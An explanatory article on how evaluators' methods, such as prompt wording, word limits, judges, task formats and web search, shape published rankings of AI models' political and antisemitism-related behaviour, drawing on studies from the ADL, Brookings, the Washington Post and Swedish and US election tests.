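# House effects and question wording in third-party rankings of AI model behaviour

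## What rankings of model behaviour measure and how they are made

Rankings of AI model behaviour order large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by how they respond to a set of test questions. The questions test conduct, such as whether a model favours one political side, treats some groups of people worse than others, or declines requests. Capability benchmarks, by contrast, order models by how many mathematics or programming problems they solve. Newspapers, think tanks, university groups, companies and campaign groups publish behavioural rankings. An evaluator is the organisation or person that designs such a test, runs it on several models and publishes the result.

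The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, published a typical ranking in January 2026, scoring six models on how well they detect and counter antisemitic and extremist content. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude first, with 80 points out of 100. Particle News' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* lists the other scores: OpenAI's ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Google's Gemini 49, Meta's Llama 31 and xAI's Grok 21. Swindle also reported the ranking, in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*.

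Some of the 59-point gap between Claude and Grok may come from the ADL's tasks, wordings and scoring rules, though most readers will take it as a fact about the models. A second evaluator with the same aim would have chosen different tasks, wordings and rules. Opinion pollsters have long dealt with the same problem. They use the term house effect for a systematic shift in one evaluator's results that comes from its methods and not from what it measures. For example, one polling firm may report consistently better figures for a party than its rivals do in the same week.

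### Who acts on the results

Scores matter because few people can check a model's behaviour themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes published scores as a stand-in for qualities that buyers cannot assess directly. Regulators are in much the same position and rely on public results, audits and incident reports. Developers also adjust their training in response to scores, so a widely read test can change the models it measures.

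*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A vendor can meet it by disclosing documents, including its evaluations. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model.

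The Office of Management and Budget added details in a December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every vendor for basic documentation. They may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics, and for tools that compare several models. Neither document names a test or sets a pass mark. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that the memo does not require independent evaluation, so vendors may in effect grade themselves.

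A Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 has since put the two principles into contract templates and called compliance mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, has mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from its own contract clause (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the clause lets the government run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. A buyer that runs these tests becomes an evaluator, and its results have house effects too.

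Officials have also acted on much less evidence than a 25,000-chat index. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta under the state's consumer protection law. The Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* relied mainly on the answers to a single request, to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last. According to American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025), the request came from MRC Free Speech America, a campaign group that had tried it on six chatbots. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) presented the proposal as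 a matter of political bias.

### From a question to a place in the table

To rank models, an evaluator chooses and words the questions, sets the context in which the models receive them, collects the models' answers, labels them, adds up each model's labels and sorts the models by total.

An item is one question or task in a test. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* took its items from the 62-question Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz, both written for people. The ADL wrote items on 37 topics and presented them as survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, documents to summarise and images to interpret. The six models it tested did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries, so their scores would have been higher on average if the ADL had used only survey questions.

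The same item can be worded in several ways. Brookings asked chatbots for "a sense of your preferences" and then insisted on one of the listed options, wording it copied from an earlier study by the researcher David Rozado. OpenAI wrote its test prompts in five political tones, from "conservative charged" to "liberal charged", and found the most bias in answers to the charged ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*. Pollsters measure the effect of wording with a split ballot, in which they randomly divide a sample in half and give each half a different wording of the same question. Any difference between the halves' answers beyond chance comes from the wording.

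Context is everything else that reaches the model along with the question. Many evaluators use an API, the interface that developers use to connect their software to a model, and a model can behave differently there than in the consumer app. Evaluators may also write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's question. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a test for The Washington Post, used an API and a system prompt that limited answers to 30 words. Brookings typed its questions into chat windows. Because of query limits, it used the paid versions of four chatbots and the free versions of three, so the context was not the same for every model in its table.

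Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and evaluators therefore draw several answers per item. Brookings drew three and kept the most frequent. Trakkr (2026), a company that publishes a monthly bias index, draws twelve answers to each of 61 questions from each of six models, for a total of 4,392. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, changed its answer across Brookings's three draws on 42.5 percent of the questions. Brookings acknowledged that keeping only the most frequent answer hides this instability from readers of the final table.

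Someone then has to decide what each answer amounts to. The judge is the person or program that labels an answer, for instance as left-leaning or as a refusal. The ADL used both human and AI judges, while Trakkr uses an inexpensive language model. To check judges against each other, researchers often report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

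A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two judges agree on 90 percent of answers, but nearly all answers deserve the same label, so the judges would agree on 80 percent by chance. Kappa is then only 0.5.

Refusals, meaning answers that decline the request openly or by avoiding it, are awkward to label. Some evaluators test only for refusals. The study behind the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), for example, found major models likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. Brookings instead tried to get past refusals by repeating the instruction to pick an option up to five times. Nearly all the chatbots picked one after one or two reminders, though Gemini kept refusing. An evaluator that stopped at the first reply would have recorded refusals where Brookings recorded political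 positions.

Combining component scores into an overall score involves choices that are easy to miss. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), a preliminary table on a University of Toronto site, grades 17 models on human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and the avoidance of harm. The overall scores of its top five models match the plain average of three component scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in first place, has component scores of 74, 100 and 68 and an overall score of 81. All five models score 100 on the second component, so including it raises their overall scores and narrows the gap between first and fifth place from 10.5 points to 7. The other two components rank the models differently. GPT-5.5 ranks above GPT-5.4 overall, but GPT-5.4 scores one point higher on the first component, so giving that component enough weight would reverse their order.

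The final step sorts the models by score, which discards the size of the gaps between them. In the ADL's table, one point separates DeepSeek from Gemini and 23 points separate Claude from ChatGPT, but each gap counts as one place in the ranking.

### The score equation

The model and the evaluator both leave their mark on a published score, and a standard equation from statistics keeps the contributions apart. For model i and evaluator j:

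score(i, j) = overall mean + model effect(i) + house effect(j) + interaction(i, j) + noise(i, j)

The overall mean is the average over all models and evaluators. The model effect, which readers hope to learn from a ranking, is how far model i scores above or below that average regardless of who tests it. The house effect moves all of evaluator j's scores by the same amount. The house-by-model interaction is how much an evaluator's method shifts some models' scores more than others'. For example, an instruction to answer briefly may lower the scores of a model that usually sets out both sides at length more than those of a model that is already terse. Noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same test by the same evaluator.

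Two features of a table need separate names here. The level is how high a model scores, and the order is which model scores above which. Subtracting one model's score from another's within a single evaluator's table shows what can affect the order:

score(A, j) − score(B, j) = difference in model effects + difference in interactions + difference in noise

The house effect cancels out because it is the same in both scores. The invented figures below show the percentage of a model's answers that an evaluator labels as left-leaning, ignoring noise.

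| Model | Mean plus model effect | With a house effect of +15 | With the same house effect and an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 65 | 53 (interaction −12) |
| B | 40 | 55 | 61 (interaction +6) |
| C | 30 | 45 | 51 (interaction +6) |
| Order | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, A, C |

A house effect of 15 points changes every figure but not the order. In the last column the average is still 55, but B now ranks above A. Within one evaluator's table, only interaction and noise can reorder the models, and only when their combined effect is larger than the difference in model effects. Models a point or two apart are therefore the most likely to change places. An interaction can also leave the order unchanged, as EuroSafeAI's constant component does when it raises the lower totals by more than the higher ones.

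A single table gives each model only one score, so readers cannot tell a model effect from an interaction. Separating the two requires several evaluators to test the same models, and separating interaction from noise also requires repeated runs. Even then, measuring house effects requires a reference point. Pollsters can measure each firm's error against a known quantity such as an election result. For contested political questions "there is no ground truth", as the Stanford researcher Hall wrote in *AI's Political Architecture*. The lack of ground truth complicates pooling, which combines several evaluators' results into one estimate with a stated uncertainty.

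### Why the level still matters

If house effects don't change the order of the models, a reader who only wants to know which of two models leans further left can ignore them. Most readers also want to know how far the models lean. Many people heard about the Post's test through headlines such as Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, where "huge" is a claim about the level of bias.

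People also compare figures from different tables. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed 30 percent less political bias than its earlier models. Anthropic's test gave GPT-5 89 percent for even-handedness, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. The Post found that a later OpenAI model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. The three percentages have different denominators, so nobody can tell from them whether OpenAI's models became more or less slanted between the tests.

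Whether a model passes also depends on the level of its score. EuroSafeAI gives its top model an A for 81 points and the next a B for 79. A house effect that lowered every score by two points would turn the A into a B without changing the ranking. The executive order likewise requires models to be neutral, not just more neutral than their competitors. An agency testing for neutrality could therefore fail every model on the market or pass them all, depending on how harsh its method was.

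### Errors and differences of purpose

Rankings can also differ because they measure different things. Grok comes last in the ADL's index with 21 points, but it scored 96 percent in Anthropic's test, one point above Claude. The ADL asked whether models recognise and rebut hateful claims, while Anthropic gave models matching requests from the left and the right and compared the quality of the answers. These results are compatible, because a model could treat both political sides alike and still fail to challenge a conspiracy theory.

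Rankings that share a label can also differ in purpose. The ADL counts hostility to Zionism as a separate category of antisemitism, and the models did worse on it than on older anti-Jewish tropes. An evaluator with a narrower definition would leave that category out and probably report higher scores. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition" of political bias. Hall recalls that in 2024 Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had harmed society more. A judge who rewards balance would give that answer full marks and one who rewards truthfulness would fail it, although the executive order requires both qualities of the same model.

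One workable test of whether a shift in scores is an error is whether the evaluator, on learning of it, would want to correct it without changing the ranking's purpose. A judge that mistakes cautious answers for refusals has made an error, and so has an evaluator who reports results from an outdated version of a model as current. The ADL would not regard its definition of antisemitism as an error. Errors and differences of definition enter the score equation through the same two terms, the house effect and the interaction, so only the evaluator's stated purpose can distinguish them. This distinction affects whether pooling scores is useful. Averaging scores from several evaluators with the same purpose can cancel errors that point in different directions, but an average of the ADL's index and Anthropic's even-handedness score would not estimate what either organization set out to measure.

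## One list of political questions in three tests

In 2025 and 2026, three evaluators asked language models largely the same list of American political questions and published very different figures. Researchers at Dartmouth College and Stanford University drew up the list and had members of the public judge the answers. The Washington Post reused the questions in June 2026, limiting each answer to 30 words and having a reporter judge them. A critic of the Post's test then repeated it on two of the six models, removing parts of the method one after another. The list hardly changed until the critic's last step, so most of the differences must come from the models, the prompt or the judge.

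### Ten thousand Americans as judges

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford wanted to measure how slanted models' answers look to readers. They put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies, on topics including the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). They also asked respondents what else they would ask a model, and added some of their suggestions. Earlier researchers had given models political quizzes, which Hall thought did not resemble how people use chatbots.

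Respondents compared anonymous answers in pairs, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that respondents said whether one answer, both or neither was biased, and then in which direction. The 10,007 respondents made 180,126 assessments, or 18 each, which gave about 250 for every combination of model and topic.

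The researchers averaged these judgements into a score for each model, where a negative score means a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17. Respondents saw a Democratic slant in its answers on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. Respondents saw no slant in its answers on 21 topics, a Democratic slant on six and a Republican slant on three.

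When the researchers grouped the models by company, OpenAI's had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Harrison also reports that on 18 of the 30 questions respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. A panel with more Republicans would therefore have rated the same answers as more slanted on average.

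Respondents rated an answer about the death penalty from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba as left-leaning. The answer argued that the death penalty should be abolished because an execution leaves no second chance, and it mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Respondents rated a Gemini answer to the same question as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning, Hall wrote in *AI's Political Architecture*.

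One objection is that readers may mistake facts they dislike for slant. The researchers replied that their topics mostly concern values, which facts cannot settle, and that members of both parties saw slant in answers on many of them. Hall nonetheless accepted that a neutral-looking answer can be wrong and a slanted-looking one correct, so a perception score is weak evidence of whether a model meets the "truth-seeking" half of the executive order.

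The team also gave the models a short instruction to take a neutral stance, a year before the Post wrote its own system prompt. With the instruction, the models' answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", respondents saw less slant in them, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using the models.

The order changed even when the evaluator and general method stayed the same. Hall and colleagues repeated the survey with the major models released by late summer 2025, and respondents rated Grok as the most left-leaning. Gemini was the only model they did not see as noticeably slanted. Grok may have overtaken OpenAI's models because of new model versions or ordinary variation between surveys. Repeating the survey on unchanged models would help distinguish between these explanations, but Harrison notes that surveys of this size are too expensive to run regularly.

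### Thirty words and one reporter

The Post replaced the panel with a single reporter, who recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. This measure is cruder than perceived slant but more transparent, because anyone can read a 30-word answer and check the label. The table below gives the shares Mediaite reported, with the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The numbers of answers in brackets are calculated from these shares and the 30 questions.

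| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% (24) | 3% (1) | 17% (5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% (21) | 7% (2) | 23% (7) |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% (15) | 3% (1) | 47% (14) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% (13) | 0% (0) | 57% (17) |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% (12) | 33% (10) | 27% (8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% (2) | 0% (0) | 93% (28) |

Grok's rank depends on the measure. It has the second-lowest share of left-only answers, and subtracting the right-only share from the left-only share leaves it tied with Gemini at 7 points, far below Claude's 43. But Grok gave both sides in only eight answers, fewer than Claude or even Arya, which Gab markets as conservative. Mediaite called Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced". That is true of Gemini on any of these measures, but Grok mostly gave one-sided answers, split roughly evenly between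 left and right.

GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have favoured for decades. On transgender rights, Grok gave only the right-leaning position. Because that position matches Elon Musk's view, The Decoder took the response as a sign that someone at xAI had intervened on the topic.

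The Post left personalisation off and checked that the models answered consistently. A consistency check protects against noise but cannot detect a house effect, because a prompt that pushes a model towards one-sided answers will push it the same way every time. With 30 questions, noise still matters for close pairs such as Claude and Grok, which are one answer apart.

Google told the Post that Gemini gives "balanced responses that don't favor any political ideology". Anthropic said that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. But a model could do well on Anthropic's test, which pairs requests from the left and the right, and still give a one-sided reply to a neutral question. OpenAI had responded to the 2025 survey by telling Fox Business that it designs ChatGPT to help people learn and explore ideas, "not to push particular viewpoints".

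OpenAI and Google are at opposite ends of both the Post's table and the first survey's, which is some evidence that the contrast between them does not depend on one evaluator's method. But DeepSeek went from nearly neutral in the survey to second-most left-leaning in the Post's test, and xAI went from second to fifth. The Post tested newer models and used a different judge and measure, so the two tables cannot show which of these changes moved DeepSeek and xAI.

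The Decoder objected to the labels because on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Gemini's answer included an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. Under the Post's rule, that answer counted as balanced, while an answer that argued only against conquest counted as left-leaning.

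### Removing the method piece by piece

The critic who repeated the Post's test made a similar objection and added that most Republicans would also reject some of the positions the Post counted as right-leaning. The critic's main complaint was that the prompt limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, which hardly anyone does when asking a chatbot a political question. The critic therefore tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 again and published the code and data.

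The critic first repeated the Post's method unchanged. GPT-5.5 again gave left-only answers about 80 percent of the time. Claude did so 38 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent in the Post's test, a difference large enough to have put it below Grok in the Post's table. The critic used language models as judges, and one of them matched the reporter on 178 of the Post's 180 labels, so the change of judge explains very little of the later results.

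The critic next removed the word limit, then the whole system prompt, and finally the questions described as fringe. The critic kept a question only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Post's method | about 80% | 38% | 42 |
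| Without the word limit | 62% | 16.7% | 45 |
| Without any system prompt | 34% | 9.3% | 25 |
| Without any system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% | 16 |

In the final version, GPT-5.5 presented both sides in 81.1 percent of its answers, and Claude did so in all of its answers. A newspaper starting from this version would have had little basis for reporting a huge liberal bias.

For the last row, unlike the rows above it, the critic collected no new answers but left some questions out of the count. The published percentages fit 150 answers per model in the third row (five to each of 30 questions) and 95 in the fourth (five to each of 19). If so, GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers without a system prompt, and 36 of them were to the 11 fringe questions that the critic dropped, as were all 14 of Claude's. GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers therefore fell between the third row and the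 fourth because the critic dropped questions, not because the model became more balanced. About two-thirds of its answers to the fringe questions were left-only, compared with about a sixth of its answers to the rest, and the Post's list included both kinds.

Whether to drop the 11 questions depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator studying how models handle live disputes between the parties has good reason to leave out military conquest, because a one-sided answer there reflects a view that most people in both parties share, while an evaluator testing whether models treat every position alike would keep it. The 30 percent threshold is also a choice, and setting it at 20 or 40 percent could have kept different questions and produced a different score.

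### How a prompt without politics changes a political score

The Post's system prompt didn't mention politics. Besides the word limit and the reading level, it included instructions not to mention details of the prompt, write in the first person or give the essay a title. The critic tested the sentences separately to find out which mattered.

The word limit had by far the largest effect. The sentence about the title came next, but the difference between it and the reading level was within the margin of error. The remaining two sentences had much smaller effects. The critic's explanation for the title sentence is a plausible guess: the word "essay" may have led the models to argue for one side, as essays often do. Paraphrases that avoided the word appeared to confirm this, but the differences between them were also within the margin of error. If each variant had 150 answers, as the main versions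 seem to have had, two shares near 50 percent would need to differ by about 11 points to rule out chance at the usual standard, even if all the answers were independent.

In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) provide better evidence on the word limit. They asked eight models 28 contested questions, with no word limit and with limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words, and checked each answer against a list of standard arguments for and against. All eight models covered fewer arguments as the limit tightened. The arguments they kept under tight limits leaned libertarian on social questions and left on economic ones. If a model normally gives a few arguments on each side but ranks the left-leaning ones higher, a 30-word limit may leave only those.

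Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also found that all eight models gave more space to libertarian and left-wing arguments in their longer answers. On this evidence, a word limit exaggerates a lean the models already have. The critic similarly suggested that the Post's prompt made it harder for models to correct a modest centre-left lean from their training.

The Post's defenders could point out that Gemini fitted both sides into 28 of its 30 answers under the same limit, so thirty words are evidently enough for a model that prioritizes balance. They could also argue that a tight limit is useful because it reveals which arguments a model prioritizes, which is why Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used short limits. The Post's 80 percent is a reasonable measure of how often GPT-5.5 gives only one side when it has almost no room. The figure is misleading if readers take it to mean that four in five of ChatGPT's ordinary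 political answers are one-sided, and an evaluator measuring ordinary answers would want to correct it.

The 2025 survey may have such effects too. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan adapted their prompt partly from that survey, and their prompt also sets length, reading level and format. The Post probably took some of its instructions from the survey as well. If so, the survey's prompt had already shaped the answers its respondents judged, though perhaps less severely.

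### What happened to the order

GPT-5.5 gave a larger share of left-only answers than Claude in every version of the test, although its share fell from about 80 percent to under 16 percent. If a model passed when at most half its answers were left-only, GPT-5.5 would have failed the first two versions and passed the others.

The gap between the models went from 42 points to 45, then 25, then 16. Removing the rest of the system prompt after the word limit lowered GPT-5.5's score by 28 points and Claude's by only 7, but Claude had fewer than 17 points left to lose, so comparing the drops in points can exaggerate the house-by-model interaction. Odds, the number of left-only answers divided by the number of all other answers, are less affected by this floor. GPT-5.5's odds were about 6.5 times Claude's under the Post's method, 8 times without the word limit and 5 times without the system prompt.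 On this measure, the prompt changed the two models' results by broadly similar proportions, and a common house effect accounts for most of the change. This ratio cannot be calculated for the last version, where Claude's odds are zero.

This stability applies to one pair of models that started far apart. The critic did not test DeepSeek, which was only three answers behind GPT-5.5 in the Post's table, or Arya and Grok, which were within two answers of Claude. A small difference in how these models respond to the test setup could change their order. Word limits may affect some models more than others, because their usual answer lengths differ widely. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study, Grok 4 wrote 181 words on average without a limit and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 422. A 30-word answer would be a sixth of Grok's usual length and a fourteenth of Claude's. The Post tested newer versions of both,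 but if they differ in the same way, its method may have made Claude look more one-sided relative to Grok than it is in normal use.

The critic also made the changes in sequence, so the size of each step depends on the ones before it. Removing the word limit lowered GPT-5.5's share by 18 points while the rest of the prompt was still in place. The drop might have been larger or smaller if the instruction about essays had been removed first. A crossed design would test all eight combinations of the word limit (with or without), the other instructions (with or without) and the question set (all 30 or the 19). The table includes only four of them. Anyone with the answers could fill in some of the others by applying the question filter to the earlier versions, without running the models again.

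Even the most favourable version does not show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. The label "both" covers answers that set out two cases evenly as well as answers that mention a conservative argument in passing before siding with the left. The critic therefore had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers again by stricter criteria. They rated 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5 percent of Claude's as showing at least some preference for the left-leaning side. GPT-5.5 gave right-leaning arguments no substantial consideration in 21.1 percent of its answers, while Claude always gave them some.

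Some of the questions were loaded, which could inflate these figures. One set government control of college courses against "academic freedom", so defending academic freedom counted as a left-leaning preference. The critic therefore added a third measure, the overall leaning of each answer, which took account of evidence, framing and conclusions. On this measure, 67.4 percent of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, and 10.5 percent of all its answers were solidly left. For Claude, 81.1 percent of answers were even-handed and 15.8 percent were centre-left. With the same questions and no system prompt, the share of GPT-5.5's answers that count as left-leaning is 15.8, 67.4 or 72.6 percent, depending on the scoring rule. Claude's share is lower under all three rules.

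These stricter scores depend on language models' judgement, and the 2025 researchers found such models poor at predicting whether people would see an answer as biased. A panel like theirs could determine how much of the remaining lean readers can see by comparing GPT-5.5's unrestricted answers with its 30-word ones.

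## The task: questionnaires, forced choices and writing requests

The critic of the Post's test changed the prompt and the list of questions, but the models answered political questions in their own words in every version. Other evaluators set quite different tasks, and the task limits which answers a model can give.

### What each task allows

An evaluator can test a model on a proposal, such as Sweden adopting the euro, in three ways. In a questionnaire, the model rates its agreement with the proposal, often on a four-point scale with no middle option. In a forced choice, it has to pick one party, candidate or answer, and the evaluator may tell it not to hedge. In a writing request, such as one for an essay or a social media post about the euro, the model can argue one side, set out both or go off topic.

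Tests for discrimination mostly use two other tasks. In a rating task, the model scores one case at a time, such as a job application, and can give every applicant the same score. In a ranking task, it puts several cases in order, so it must place some applicants above others unless the evaluator permits ties.

A list of options can produce an answer that a model would rarely give unprompted. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) showed five models ranking requests they had received earlier, each covering four applications, and asked what each request had been for. Some of the requests contained a disguised comparison between racial groups. The models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of five options for 70 percent of these disguised requests, but described only 2 percent that way in their own words. For placebo requests, which contained no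 racial comparison, the figures were 74 and 5 percent. The researchers scored the open answers with a keyword rule that nobody had checked against human readers. The rule may have missed some answers that mentioned fairness or bias, but probably not enough to explain a gap of nearly 70 points.

Questionnaires can also mislead because a model may favour one response whatever the question. Barmettler (2026) found that 66 models from 27 families came out centre-left on abstract political questionnaires, but that this lean did not carry over to concrete Swiss referendum questions. Grok and Mistral voted No in 83 to 94 percent of the referendums, regardless of the proposals' political direction. A model that usually votes No would look right-wing on a list of mostly left-wing proposals, and vice versa.

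Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini repeatedly refused to answer the Brookings quizzes. But slightly different versions of both refused fewer than 1 percent of the requests in a large test of political writing in Sweden.

### Writing requests before the Swedish election

That test came from a team led by Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish voting guides, which are websites that match users with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined these 107 proposals with 77 writing tasks based on real users' requests, including speeches, policy briefs and Instagram captions. Each combination had three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. Six models produced a total of 148,302 responses in July and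 August 2026.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, either rated each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con" or marked it as a refusal. The researchers set aside 540 texts for two people to label independently, but had not finished this check when they published.

On neutral requests, at least half of GPT's texts were balanced or ambivalent for 77 of the 107 issues. The same was true on 43 issues for Gemini, 31 for Claude, 22 for Mistral, 11 for DeepSeek and 9 for Grok. At least half of Grok's texts argued only in favour of the proposal on 50 issues, and at least half of DeepSeek's did so on 38. No model wrote mostly against any proposal.

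These counts are weak evidence of a left or right leaning, because the list included proposals from both sides, such as a wealth tax and lower income taxes. They may also partly reflect obedience, since the researchers' example of a neutral request is for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a model that argues for the euro may just be following the instruction. When the request explicitly named a side, all six models usually complied, arguing in favour 83 to 93 percent of the time when told to and against 97 to 99 percent of the time.

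Grok differed politically from the other five models on particular issues. The researchers averaged each model's labels into a position from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour). On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03. Grok also scored higher than the others on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+1.92 compared with +0.79) and lower on a third legal gender (−0.46 compared with +0.83). Grok's position was the more conservative one on both gender proposals. A habit of agreeing with proposals cannot explain both results, because it would have raised both scores.

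On the third-gender question, Grok wrote exclusively in favour in 11 of the 77 tasks, exclusively against in 20, and gave a balanced or unclear text in 25. The rest were mixed texts and refusals. An evaluator who had set only one of these tasks could have recorded Grok as a supporter, an opponent or neutral.

Which model is the outlier depends on the measure. Grok's positions had the lowest average correlation with those of the other models, at 0.63, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for the rest. But GPT's positions had a larger average absolute difference from the others, 0.43 points compared with Grok's 0.35, because GPT stayed close to zero where the others took sides.

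The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presented this as a sign of moderation. That is hard to judge because the voting guides code parties as −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each issue, never as 0. A perfectly neutral model would therefore be one or two points away from every party on every issue, and nearest to the party with the most −1 and +1 answers, whatever that party stood for. The models' average distances from the parties ranged from 1.45 to 1.92, within the range a perfectly neutral model would produce.

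### Forced choices in the US midterms

In October 2026, Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran a forced-choice test on two models through their APIs. It asked them whom to vote for in the US midterm elections and told them: "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92 percent of the time.

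Both percentages leave out refusals. 林 (2026) used Convovo's published data for a Taiwanese news article, *AI也有政黨傾向？*, and counted 479 races with three answers per model in each, or 1,437 answers per model. GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times, despite the instruction. With refusals included, GPT picked a Democrat in 75 percent of its answers and Grok picked a Republican in 66 percent.

Local politics does not explain the split. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

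Web search, which both models could use before answering, may explain part of it. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers, while GPT relied heavily on sources including Wikipedia and the Associated Press. Parikh then switched search off and gave the models the candidates' names in 30 races. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of them, but Grok refused in 27. 林 reports that in the full set of 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441 and GPT did so in 43.

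Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was "in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training, and that Grok's came from its searches. The evidence on GPT is fairly strong, because its lean persisted without search. The evidence on Grok is weaker, because the follow-up removed search and also showed Grok the candidates' names and parties, which may itself have made it refuse. Convovo also ran a version without search that kept the original question, and comparing it with the follow-up would help separate the two effects. Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) of extra input that the researchers had not written and could not read.

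Other election studies also suggest that search should be treated separately. Before Japan's February 2026 election, Miyazaki and Hall gave five models descriptions of invented voters and asked which party each voter should support, collecting 36,300 observations. According to Stanford APARC, the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, which the researchers attributed to the information the models could find online. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) found that, for questions about US Senate races, Grok favoured The New York Times, a different kind of source from a Christian voter guide. A model's sources apparently depend on the question, so a test with search switched on measures the model together with the web pages it finds.

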